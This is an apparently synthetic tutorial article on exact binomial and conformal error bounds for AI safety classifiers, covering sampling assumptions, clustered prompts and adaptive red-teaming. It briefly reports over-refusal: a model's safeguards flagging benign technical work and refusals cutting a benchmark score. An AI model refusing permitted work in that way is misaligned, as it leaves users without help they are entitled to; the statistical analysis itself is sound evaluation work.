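# Finite-sample, distribution-free error bounds for classifiers when the data are not exchangeable

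## Error rates, sampling assumptions and what a bound promises

A finite-sample, distribution-free error bound is an upper limit on a classifier's error rate, computed from a limited number of labelled examples. "Finite-sample" means that the bound holds at the actual sample size, not only as the sample grows without limit. "Distribution-free" means that it holds whatever distribution the examples come from. Exact binomial bounds, the older method, use a count of errors to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, uses labelled examples to attach a guaranteed error rate to predictions about new ones. Both methods rely on an assumption about how the evaluator gathered the examples, which safety testers of AI systems often break by choosing each test case after seeing how the system handled earlier ones.

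Suppose a classifier screens the prompts people send to a chatbot and either flags each one or lets it through. An evaluator runs it on 500 harmful prompts that the developers kept out of training, and it lets 5 through. A harmful prompt that gets through is a miss, and a harmless prompt that the classifier flags is a false alarm. Similar automated checks run on every request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and benign technical work sometimes triggers them, according to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

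### The rate belongs to a source of prompts

Five in 500 is 1%, but that figure describes 500 particular prompts. The evaluator wants a probability, and a probability needs a source. Let Q be any procedure that produces harmful prompts at random, such as a random draw from last month's abuse reports. The miss rate under Q is

m(Q) = Pr(the classifier lets X through), where X is a harmful prompt drawn from Q.

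The false-alarm rate has the same form: it is the probability that the classifier flags a prompt drawn from a source of harmless prompts. The target rate is the exact error probability that an evaluator wants to bound. It has a definite value only after the evaluator specifies the source, the rule for labelling prompts as harmful or harmless, and the classifier.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same distinction for attack success rates, the share of attacks that get undesirable behaviour out of an AI system. The observed share estimates a quantity that depends on a distribution over prompts, a criterion of success and the conditions of the test, and many studies leave these vague. A precise criterion can still be a bad one, such as counting a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". The quantity being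 estimated also depends on the unit of counting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported 4 bad outcomes among 328 held-out prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the rate per prompt and the rate per response are different targets, and the card gives no error count for the 1,640 responses.

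The same classifier can have a different miss rate when the source of prompts changes. Suppose harmful prompts come in two kinds, and the classifier misses 0.5% of kind A and 10.5% of kind B. A source that produces 95% A and 5% B has a miss rate of 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%, which is consistent with the evaluator's 5 misses in 500. An even mixture has a miss rate of 5.5%.

Published results show swings of this size. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents ARBITER, a language model that writes out the case for and against a prompt's being safe before it gives a verdict. One version, which learned from a collection called WildGuardMix, had these error rates on five test sets:

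| Test set | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 7.84% | 38.45% |
| WildGuardMix | 13.66% | 6.18% |
| ToxicChat | 12.15% | 5.19% |
| WildJailbreak | 3.85% | 7.62% |
| XSTest | 3.00% | 4.80% |

The miss rate is highest on WildGuardMix, the model's own dataset. On AEGIS2.0 the model flags more than a third of the harmless prompts, six times its rate on WildGuardMix. Some of that gap may come from differences in what the collections label as harmful, but changing the labelling rule also changes the target rate. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 are similarly uneven. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. A false-alarm rate measured on everyday office requests would have been of little use in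 predicting that drop.

Kaur gives a short argument that a classifier's miss rates on two sources can be arbitrarily far apart. Suppose the classifier catches everything except prompts in some region of prompt space, where it misses every one. If 1% of prompts from the test source Q and 99% of prompts from the deployment source P fall in that region, the miss rate is 1% on Q and 99% on P. A larger sample from Q gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate on Q but no information about the rate on P. Deriving a bound for P from a bound for Q therefore requires an assumption that links the two sources.

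### What "95% confidence" means

For 5 misses in 500 independent draws from Q, the exact binomial method gives this result: with 95% confidence, the miss rate is below 2.1%. Write U for the upper bound that the method returns. The guarantee is

Pr(m(Q) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ, for every source Q.

Here the failure probability δ, the allowed chance that the stated bound is false, is 0.05. The probability that the bound holds is its coverage. A more cautious evaluator can set δ to 0.01, which loosens the bound to about 2.6% on the same data.

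The miss rate m(Q) in this formula is an unknown constant, while U is random because it depends on which 500 prompts the evaluator drew. Another sample might contain 2 misses and give a bound of about 1.3%, or 9 misses and give a bound of about 3.1%. If the true rate is 2%, every sample with 4 misses or fewer gives a false bound, because the bound is below 2%. Such samples occur 2.8% of the time, which is within the 5% that δ allows. The guarantee is only that the probability of a false bound is at most 5%, whatever the true rate. An evaluator who uses the method in many separate evaluations will therefore publish false bounds in at most about 5% of them.

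Once the sample is in, the bound of 2.1% is either true or false, and the method does not assign a probability to it. Reading the result as a 95% probability that this classifier's miss rate lies below 2.1% is therefore a mistake, which *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". Assigning a probability to the miss rate would require a prior, a view of which rates were plausible before the test. Training does not seem to prevent the mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misreadings of statistical results in every group.

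*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) shows how a method's error rate can differ from the chance that a particular prediction is wrong. A conformal method can return a set of labels that should contain the true one 95% of the time. With two possible labels, the set sometimes contains both, and is certainly right, and sometimes contains neither, and is certainly wrong. The 95% still correctly describes the method before the data arrive, but it is useless as betting odds on a particular set that has already been returned.

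Coverage describes repetitions of the whole exercise, so it also depends on how the evaluator samples. A distribution-free bound therefore still relies on assumptions about the sampling, even though it assumes nothing about the shape of Q. Suppose that m(Q) is 1%, and that a software bug makes the evaluator draw one prompt from Q and copy it 500 times. Each of the 500 entries, taken alone, has distribution Q. But 99% of the time the classifier catches the prompt, the evaluator counts 0 misses in 500, and the binomial formula returns an upper bound of 0.6%, which is below m(Q). The "95%" bound is therefore false 99% of the time.

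### Four ways to gather examples

Some sampling conditions are stricter than others. In the examples below, a red ball stands for a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, and a white ball for one it caught.

Draws are **independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.)** when each has the same probabilities, whatever came before. For example, if a bag holds 1 red ball and 99 white ones, and someone puts each ball back and shakes the bag before drawing again, every draw has a 1% chance of red. A program samples test prompts this way if it picks each one at random from a fixed log, with every entry eligible every time. I.i.d. sampling is the strongest of the four conditions, and the binomial formula relies on it.

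Examples are **exchangeable** if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. All i.i.d. examples are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. If two balls are drawn without replacement from a bag of one red ball and 99 white ones, the chance of red then white is 1/100 × 1 = 1/100, and the chance of white then red is 99/100 × 1/99 = 1/100. Both orders are equally likely, but the draws are dependent because a second red is impossible after the first. Similarly, an evaluator who shuffles a file of 10,000 harmful prompts and tests the first 500 has a sample that is exchangeable but not independent.

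Exchangeable examples can also be positively dependent, so that one outcome makes the same outcome more likely next time. In an example from Shafer and Vovk, one of two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is picked at random and tossed twice. Two heads have probability 0.41, compared with 0.25 for independent fair tosses, and a head on the first toss raises the chance of a head on the second from 0.5 to 0.82. The tosses are still exchangeable, because heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability 0.09. An evaluator who picked one of two prompt suppliers at random and took all 500 prompts from it would be in the same position. Even a large sample would reveal only that supplier's miss rate. The prompt copied 500 times is the extreme case. That sample is also exchangeable, and the binomial bound fails on it. Exchangeability does guarantee a symmetry between old and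 new examples. If 501 exchangeable prompts contain k misses, the last prompt is a miss with probability k/501. Conformal prediction relies on that symmetry and does not need independence.

Draws can be independent without being identically distributed. One example is drawing one ball from each of 500 bags that hold different shares of red balls, in an order fixed in advance. No draw affects any other, but the order matters because a red ball is likelier at some positions than at others. The same is true of prompts when an evaluator takes 250 at random from January's traffic and 250 from June's, after users have changed their habits. If January's prompts are all of kind A and June's are all of kind B, the miss rate is 0.5% in January and 10.5% in June, and the average over the test, 5.5%, matches neither month. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022)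 treats drift of this kind and dependence between examples as separate ways to lose exchangeability. Exchangeable draws can also be dependent, so neither independence nor exchangeability implies the other.

When draws are **adaptively chosen**, the person drawing looks at each ball before deciding which bag to use next. Suppose 1 ball in 10 is red in bag A and 5 in 10 are red in bag B, and each ball is put back after its colour is noted. The person starts with A, stays with a bag after a red ball and switches after a white one. Red then white has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while white then red has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the draws are not exchangeable. They are also not independent, because the first colour decides which bag supplies the second ball. Each draw still has a definite chance of red given everything seen so far, either 0.1 or 0.5. The corresponding quantity for prompt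 t is the conditional miss probability, p_t. Over a long run, 36% of the balls are red. With the same two bags, switching after red and staying after white lowers the share to 17%.

### Red-teaming as a way of collecting data

Red-teaming means searching for a system's failures by acting as its adversary. In its iterative form, a person or program submits a prompt to the classifier, sees the verdict, and then revises the prompt or tries a new one. The tester logs each prompt and verdict, and stops when time runs out or when there seems to be enough to report. A campaign is one complete effort of this kind, with its own operator or random seed. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat red-teaming as one form of adaptive testing, in which practitioners often assemble only 10 to 50 cases and decide what to test next, and when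 to stop, as results come in. Adaptive testing suits the search for failures because a tester who has found a weak spot learns more by staying near it than by returning to random prompts.

Suppose the 5 misses in 500 came from such a campaign. The calculation would still give 2.1%, but the evaluator could no longer name a source Q from which the 500 prompts were drawn independently. Like the 36% and the 17%, the observed 1% would depend partly on how the tester chose prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that arbitrary adaptive sampling cannot test a system's average performance. Other target rates remain open, such as the average of the conditional miss probabilities p_t over the prompts the tester tried. Which bounds hold, and for which target rate, when each prompt may depend on all the earlier results?

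## Exact binomial bounds for a fixed test set

In the simplest setting, the evaluator fixes the classifier, the source Q, the number of prompts n and the failure probability δ before testing begins. The evaluator then draws n harmful prompts independently from Q and counts k misses. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, derived limits for an unknown proportion in this setting and published charts of them. Their upper limit is the exact binomial bound used earlier to get 2.1% for 5 misses in 500.

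The same calculation bounds the false-alarm rate, with harmless prompts in place of harmful ones. For the miss rate, n includes only the harmful prompts in a labelled sample, so it can be smaller than the sample itself. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example from text classification in which a quarter of the texts are positive, so an evaluator who needs 99 positive texts has to label 396.

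### Inverting the binomial tail

We write p for the unknown miss rate m(Q) and K for the number of misses, which is random until the results are observed. The derivation has four steps, and each of the first three uses an assumption.

1. Each prompt is a miss with probability p. This step uses a **constant error probability**: every prompt comes from the same source and meets the same classifier.
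2. A particular sequence of results with j misses has probability p^j (1 − p)^(n−j). Multiplying the separate probabilities uses **independence**.
3. There are C(n, j) = n!/(j!(n − j)!) sequences with j misses, so the probability of k or fewer misses is F(k; p) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k. This step uses a **fixed n**, one that does not depend on the results.
4. For k below n, F(k; p) falls steadily as p rises. The upper bound U(k) is the value of p at which F(k; p) = δ. If every prompt is a miss, the bound is 1. This step is only algebra.

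If a classifier has 5 misses in 500 test cases, a true miss rate of 1% fits the result well, since the chance of 5 or fewer misses at that rate is 62%. The chance falls to 6.5% at a rate of 2% and to 1.4% at 2.5%. The upper bound is 2.09%, because the chance is 5% at that rate and lower at any higher rate.

The bound is false when U(K) is below the true rate p. Because F falls as p rises, this happens exactly when F(K; p) is below δ, which means that K is unusually small for that rate. Let k* be the largest count for which F(k*; p) is below δ. The bound is false only if K is at most k*, which has probability F(k*; p), and this is below δ. If no such count exists, the bound is never false.

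Statistical software usually computes the bound from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. To see the connection, imagine n random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and treat each number below p as a miss. The count of such numbers has the same binomial distribution as K. There are k or fewer of them exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is above p, and that number has a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Setting the probability equal to δ gives

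U(k) = the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

For 5 misses in 500 at 95%, this is the 0.95 quantile of Beta(6, 495), or 2.09%.

Since K is a whole number, the probability of a false bound is usually below δ. With 500 prompts, the bound is never lower than 0.6%, so it always holds for a classifier whose true miss rate is 0.4%. The probability of a false bound approaches 5% only when the true rate is just above one of the possible values of U. MIT's *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) proves the matching result for the two-sided interval, which splits δ between a lower and an upper limit.

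The evaluator has to choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the data. For 0 misses in 500, the two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 0.7%, while the one-sided bound is 0.6%. For a 99% interval on 20 trials, MIT's notes show that switching from two-sided to one-sided when no misses turn up lowers the coverage to 98.7% at some true rates, even though the lower limit is already zero in that case. If a miss bound and a false-alarm bound must hold together with 95% confidence, the evaluator can set δ to 0.025 for each, which raises the bound for 5 misses in 500 to 2.3%.

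### The rule of three

With no misses, the sum in step 3 has only one term, (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to δ gives

U(0) = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For n = 500 and δ = 0.05, U(0) is 0.597%. Since ln(1 − p) is never more than −p, U(0) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. The natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so the 95% bound after n error-free results is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6. The rule slightly overstates the exact bound, but the difference matters only in very small tests. For 10 error-free results, the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%.

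The formula can also be solved for the sample size. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 clean results, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, where a clean run gives a bound of 0.57%. Such a run is good evidence against a miss rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because at that rate a run of 520 prompts would still be clean 59% of the time.

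A single miss raises the number of prompts needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473, but the bound is valid only if n is fixed in advance, as in step 3. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 prompts, sees one miss, and adds 174 more, hoping to finish with one miss in 473. If the true miss rate is 1%, the first 299 prompts wrongly yield a bound below 1% in 5.0% of cases, and the extension does so in another 2.6%. The total, 7.6%, exceeds δ. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found the same mistake in published algorithms that keep sampling until a fixed-n interval is narrow enough.

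### What the test set has to be like

Langford (2005) calls this result the test set bound in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* and describes independent sampling as its only unverifiable assumption. The developer must also commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples, so the prompts have to stay out of training, and testing many classifiers on one set needs a correction. In practice, independence may hold only approximately. In Langford's example, a forecaster who predicts rain on 100 days can treat well-separated days as independent, but consecutive days share weather systems.

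The error probability can be constant even if Q mixes easy prompts with hard ones, because each random draw from Q has the same overall chance of being a miss. The probability does change if the vendor updates the classifier halfway through the test, or if the source shifts, as in the January and June example. Trials whose probabilities are unequal or depend on earlier results need a different argument.

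The evaluator may discard some prompts after drawing them, as long as the rule for keeping a prompt depends only on that prompt. *COIN* (Wang, Duan et al., 2025) uses this fact for question answering, where a system withholds any answer whose uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the remaining questions are still i.i.d. draws, but from a narrower distribution, and the Beta formula bounds the error rate on that distribution. Similarly, an evaluator could keep only the prompts longer than 200 words and bound the miss rate on such prompts. The argument fails for a rule such as "keep prompts that resemble the last miss", because whether a prompt stays then depends on other results.

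### Hoeffding's bound and the approximate intervals

Hoeffding's inequality gives a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator. Its derivation starts from the same probability F(k; p). For any positive number λ, Markov's inequality gives

F(k; p) ≤ e^(λk) E[e^(−λK)] = e^(λk) (1 − p + p e^(−λ))^n.

The equality uses independence, which turns the expected value of a product into a product of expected values, and a constant p, which makes the n factors identical. Choosing the best λ gives, for p above k/n,

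F(k; p) ≤ exp(−n D), where D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) and q = k/n.

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the observed share q lies from the rate p. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ already gives a valid bound. Hoeffding's version simplifies it further by replacing D with the smaller quantity 2(p − q)², so that

U = k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 500 prompts, the square-root term in Hoeffding's bound is 5.5%, even with no misses. The bound treats the results as if they varied as much as fair coin tosses, but they vary much less when misses are rare. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take 14,979 prompts without a miss using Hoeffding's bound, compared with 299 using the exact method. The difference is smaller for moderate error rates. For 38 errors in 100, Langford obtains a two-sided 90% interval of 26% to 50% from Hoeffding's inequality and 30% to 47% from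 the exact calculation. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for scores between 0 and 1, such as a graded harm rating, to which the binomial formula does not apply.

Two other common methods approximate the binomial distribution with a normal curve. The normal-approximation interval, also called the Wald interval, adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed share: U = q + 1.645 √(q(1 − q)/n) for a one-sided 95% bound. The Wilson interval uses the standard error at the candidate rate p instead of at the observed share, and solves for p. The methods compare as follows for 500 prompts:

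| One-sided 95% bound | 0 misses | 5 misses | Guaranteed at every true rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.60% | 2.09% | Yes |
| Relative entropy | 0.60% | 2.51% | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 5.47% | 6.47% | Yes |
| Wilson | 0.54% | 2.04% | No |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 1.73% | No |

The normal approximation fails badly when the miss rate is near zero. If the test set contains no misses, the estimated standard error is zero and the upper bound is 0%. When the true miss rate is 0.2%, 37% of samples of 500 contain no misses, and the "95%" bound is false in all of them. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, has the same defect because resampling a test set with no misses never produces one.

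Recent simulations confirm that these failures matter at the test-set sizes used in many language-model evaluations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results for true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the normal-approximation intervals had 92.5% coverage instead of 95%. That figure is an average over all rates, so it understates the problem for a classifier that misses very little. Anglin studied recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds, or one minus the miss rate. When recall was high and there were fewer than 50 cases, the normal approximation's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Coverage can also fall short at moderate rates, as in an example in MIT's notes where it is only 91.9% for 40 trials with a true rate of 50%.

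These studies mostly recommend approximations over the exact method. Bowyer and colleagues favour the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chooses Wilson for pass-or-fail data after simulating evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and advises strongly against bootstrap intervals at that size. They aim for coverage close to 95% on average, which is reasonable for comparing models. A safety claim needs a bound that holds whatever the true rate is, which Wilson does not provide. If the true error rate is 0.54%, 500 test items have a 6.7% chance of producing no errors, and the Wilson bound is then slightly below the true rate.

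*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) treats the extra width of exact intervals as a drawback, but also notes that some regulators require them. For 5 misses in 500, the extra width is 0.05 percentage points.

### Clustered prompts

Test sets often contain families of related prompts. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 templates and makes 10 paraphrases of each, for 500 prompts in all. If the classifier misses one paraphrase, it is more likely to miss the other nine. Step 2 of the derivation is then wrong, because the joint probability of errors within a family is no longer the product of their individual probabilities.

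Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. Let b be the number of prompts in each cluster, and let ρ be the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same cluster. A single result has variance v = p(1 − p). The total for a cluster has b variance terms, each equal to v, and b(b − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρv. Its variance is therefore bv[1 + (b − 1)ρ], whereas independent prompts would give bv. The ratio is the design effect:

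design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

With b = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The observed miss share then varies as much as it would with 500/1.9 ≈ 263 independent prompts, which is the effective sample size.

Measured correlations can be much larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 language-model answers to each of 120 prompts and found an intraclass correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions generated from each rule, the correlation averaged 0.896. The effective sample size was about 130, and the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Neither study tested a safety classifier, but both had the kind of repetition found in template-based prompt sets.

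Kaur rejects putting the effective sample size into the exact formula. The substitution would turn five misses in 500 into 2.6 misses in 263.2 trials. Software would accept those numbers, because a Beta distribution can have fractional parameters, and would return a bound of 2.7%. But the formula was derived by counting sequences of independent results, and no sequence can have 263.2 results with 2.6 misses.

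A second objection is that the design effect matches only the variance of the miss share, while the exact bound depends on the probability of a low count, which can differ between data sets with the same ρ. With a true miss rate of 1%, 50 templates of 10 prompts and ρ = 0.1, the probability of a run with no misses is 3.0% if each template has its own miss probability, drawn from a Beta distribution. It is 1.1% if one template in ten produces ten identical results and the rest produce independent ones. The formula for 263.2 independent trials gives 7.1%. The substitution is therefore cautious in both cases, but only because ρ is known. In a real test the evaluator has to estimate ρ, and a test with no misses gives no information about how they cluster.

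Approximate formulas can take a fractional sample size because they don't depend on counting sequences. Anglin simulated 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, and used the effective sample size in the Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified form of the Wilson interval. Coverage was 93.0%, rising to 94.7% after a further correction for the small number of people. For safety evaluations, Kaur suggests a beta-binomial model, in which cluster miss probabilities follow a Beta distribution, or generalized estimating equations, a regression method that allows for correlation within clusters. With ρ fixed at 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of 0.85% for no misses in the 50 templates. This bound is not distribution-free, because it depends on the assumed shape of the variation between templates. Kaur would report it beside an exact bound on the raw counts, but the exact bound keeps its 95%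 guarantee only if the prompts are independent.

An evaluator can get a guarantee without modeling how prompts are correlated by counting templates instead of prompts. A template counts as a failure if the classifier misses any of its 10 prompts. If the 50 templates are independent draws from a source of templates, the exact method applies with n = 50, whatever the correlation within a template. The miss rate per prompt cannot exceed the failure rate per template, so an upper bound on the failure rate also bounds the miss rate. With no failures the bound is 5.8%, almost ten times the 0.6% that 500 independent prompts would give. Much of that difference comes from making no assumption about how the ten paraphrases are related.

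### A hidden rate that differs between runs

Exchangeable prompts can form a single large cluster, and the exact bound can then be far below the target rate. Suppose nine out of ten suppliers sell prompts that the classifier always catches, and the tenth sells prompts it misses half the time. An evaluator picks one supplier at random and takes 100 prompts from it, so the prompts are exchangeable but not independent. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%.

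The evaluator picks a good supplier 90% of the time and then sees no errors in 100 prompts. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 3% in these cases, so the nominal 95% bound falls below the overall error rate of 5% in 90% of evaluations. Testing more prompts from the same supplier moves the bound further below the overall rate, since 500 prompts without an error would lower it to 0.6%. The intraclass correlation in this example is 0.47, so 100 prompts have an effective sample size of 2.09. Ten thousand prompts from the same supplier would raise that only to 2.11.

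Bruno de Finetti's theorem identifies what the bound does cover. Take a sequence of hit-or-miss results that could continue indefinitely and is exchangeable throughout. The theorem shows that there is a random rate Θ such that, once Θ has taken a value, the results are i.i.d. with that miss probability. A particular sequence of n results with k misses therefore has probability

E[Θ^k (1 − Θ)^(n−k)],

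where the expected value averages over the possible values of Θ. In the example, Θ is 0 with probability 0.9 and 50% with probability 0.1.

Within one run, Θ is fixed and the results are i.i.d., so every step of the Clopper-Pearson derivation works with Θ in place of p. The bound is at least Θ with probability 1 − δ or more for each possible value of Θ, and hence also on average:

Pr(Θ ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ.

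The exact bound thus covers Θ, the hidden rate of this run. The average over runs, E[Θ], differs from Θ unless Θ never varies, which is the i.i.d. case. In the supplier example, the bound falls below Θ only if the evaluator picks the bad supplier and still sees 41 or fewer misses in 100. This happens with probability 0.4%, so the bound covers the hidden rate 99.6% of the time, but it covers the overall rate only 10% of the time. The software bug that copies one prompt 500 times is another example, with a hidden rate of either 0 or 1.

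The relevant rate depends on where the classifier will be used. If all future prompts will come from the supplier in the test, the evaluator wants Θ, and the 3% bound is correct. If they will come from newly chosen suppliers, the evaluator wants the 5% average and has to sample suppliers as well as prompts. If the classifier has no misses on a test with one prompt from each of 59 independently chosen suppliers, the bound is just under 5%.

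### Sampling from a finite file

De Finetti's theorem applies to exchangeable sequences that can be extended indefinitely. A shuffled file is finite, so each miss the evaluator finds leaves one fewer to find. A hidden error rate cannot produce this negative dependence. The exact method has a version for finite files.

Suppose a file holds N harmful prompts, of which the classifier would miss M, and the evaluator tests n of them, chosen at random without replacement. The number of misses in the test follows the hypergeometric distribution:

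Pr(K = k) = C(M, k) C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n).

The only assumption is that every set of n prompts is equally likely to be the test set. The upper bound on M is the largest whole number for which the probability of k or fewer misses is at least δ. The proof of coverage is the same as before.

If 500 prompts sampled from a file of 10,000 all come back clean, the 95% upper bound is 58 missed prompts in the file, or 0.58%. The binomial formula gives 0.60%, so sampling without replacement makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the file. For a file of only 1,000 prompts, the same result gives a bound of 4 missed prompts, or 0.4%.

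The bound holds even if the file contains ten paraphrases of every prompt, because the file is fixed and the only randomness comes from how the evaluator selects prompts from it. The bound covers only the miss rate over that file. To extend it to prompts not yet written, the evaluator has to treat the file as a sample from a wider source, and its 50 templates then count as 50 clusters again.

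## Conformal prediction and thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

The exact binomial bound applies to a classifier whose flagging threshold is already fixed. Often, though, the classifier gives each prompt a harm score, and the developer has to choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below some limit, such as 5%. Conformal prediction sets this threshold by ranking the scores of exchangeable examples.

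### The rank argument

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of n calibration examples, which are labelled examples kept out of training, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of a new example. Assume that the n + 1 scores are exchangeable and, for now, that no two are equal. The rank of the new score is its position when all n + 1 scores are sorted from smallest to largest. Then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

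To prove it, imagine the n + 1 scores written on cards, and suppose that we see the values but not the order in which they arrived. Exchangeability makes all (n + 1)! orders equally likely. A particular card comes last in n! of them, because the other n cards can take any order. The probability that this card holds the new score is therefore n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1). The answer is the same whatever values the cards show, so it also holds before anyone looks at them. Adding up the first k ranks gives

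Pr(the new score is among the k smallest of the n + 1) = k/(n + 1).

The bound still holds with tied scores, because breaking ties at random keeps the ranks uniform. A new score strictly below the kth smallest calibration score always has rank k or lower, so the probability of such a score is at most k/(n + 1).

The argument requires a scoring rule that treats all n + 1 examples alike. A model trained on the calibration examples may give them unusually good scores, and the new example's score is then no longer exchangeable with theirs. Choosing between two trained models by their performance on the calibration set causes a milder form of the same problem.

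### Prediction sets

Split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002, turns the rank argument into sets of labels. It takes its name from the split between training and calibration data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present it in roughly these steps, where α is the allowed error probability:

1. Using only the training data, choose a function s(x, y) that is large when label y fits input x badly. A common choice is minus the model's estimated probability of y.
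2. Compute Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for each calibration example and its true label.
3. Sort these scores and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If that position is beyond n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The set contains the true label exactly when the new example's score is at most q, which has probability at least 1 − α by the rank argument. If no scores are tied, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it is close to 1 − α when n is large.

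With 99 calibration examples and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest score. If q is −0.2, the set for a new prompt contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives "harmful" a probability of 90%, the set contains only that label, but at 70% it contains both labels. A poor model produces larger sets without losing coverage.

Full conformal prediction retrains the model for every candidate label, which takes more computation but removes the need to split the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that any method with guaranteed coverage for exchangeable data is a case of full conformal prediction with some score, provided that the method ignores the order of its training examples. A developer who finds the prediction sets too large therefore needs a better score more than a different method.

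### A threshold for harmful prompts

Coverage averages over both labels, so it can hide a high miss rate. If 95% of prompts are harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless has 95% coverage and a miss rate of 100%. Class-conditional calibration controls misses by using only the harmful calibration prompts. If the full data set is exchangeable, the harmful prompts in it are exchangeable with one another, so the rank argument still applies. The share of harmful prompts in the calibration data need not match the share in use.

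Suppose a developer has 99 harmful calibration prompts, and a high score now means that the classifier considers a prompt harmful. If the five lowest scores are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.22, the developer sets the threshold at 0.22 and flags anything at or above it. The classifier misses the next harmful prompt only if its score is below the fifth-lowest calibration score. Its score would then be among the five lowest of all 100, which has a probability of at most 5/100 = 5%.

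For another limit α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. A 5% limit needs at least 19 harmful prompts, because with 18 or fewer, k is zero and the classifier has to flag everything. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. If half of all harmless prompts score above 0.22, the classifier flags half of them.

### The miss rate after calibration

The 5% is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the next prompt. Once the developer has set the threshold at 0.22, the classifier's miss rate on new prompts from Q is fixed, and it may be above 5%.

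If the prompts are i.i.d. and their scores have a continuous distribution, that miss rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution exactly across calibration sets. Let G(s) be the probability that a harmful prompt scores below s. The values G(S₁), …, G(S₉₉) are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The miss rate at the chosen threshold is G of the 5th smallest score, which is the 5th smallest of these 99 uniform values. Its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. One calibration set in twenty gives a miss rate above 9.0%, and 44% give one above 5%.

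The exact binomial bound uses the same distribution. The threshold lets through 4 of the 99 calibration prompts, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound for 4 misses in 99 is the 0.95 quantile of Beta(5, 95), or 9.0%. The two calculations agree because both are based on the same ordered uniform numbers. The developer can therefore apply the exact bound to the calibration prompts, even though those prompts determined the threshold, as long as the developer fixed the rank in advance. The bound no longer holds if the developer inspects several thresholds and keeps the one that looks best.

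A more cautious developer can choose a lower rank. For 99 harmful prompts the options are:

| Threshold | Average miss rate | 95% upper bound on the actual miss rate | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest score | 1% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 2nd smallest | 2% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 3rd smallest | 3% | 6.2% | 12.2% |
| 4th smallest | 4% | 7.6% | 26.5% |
| 5th smallest | 5% | 9.0% | 44.5% |

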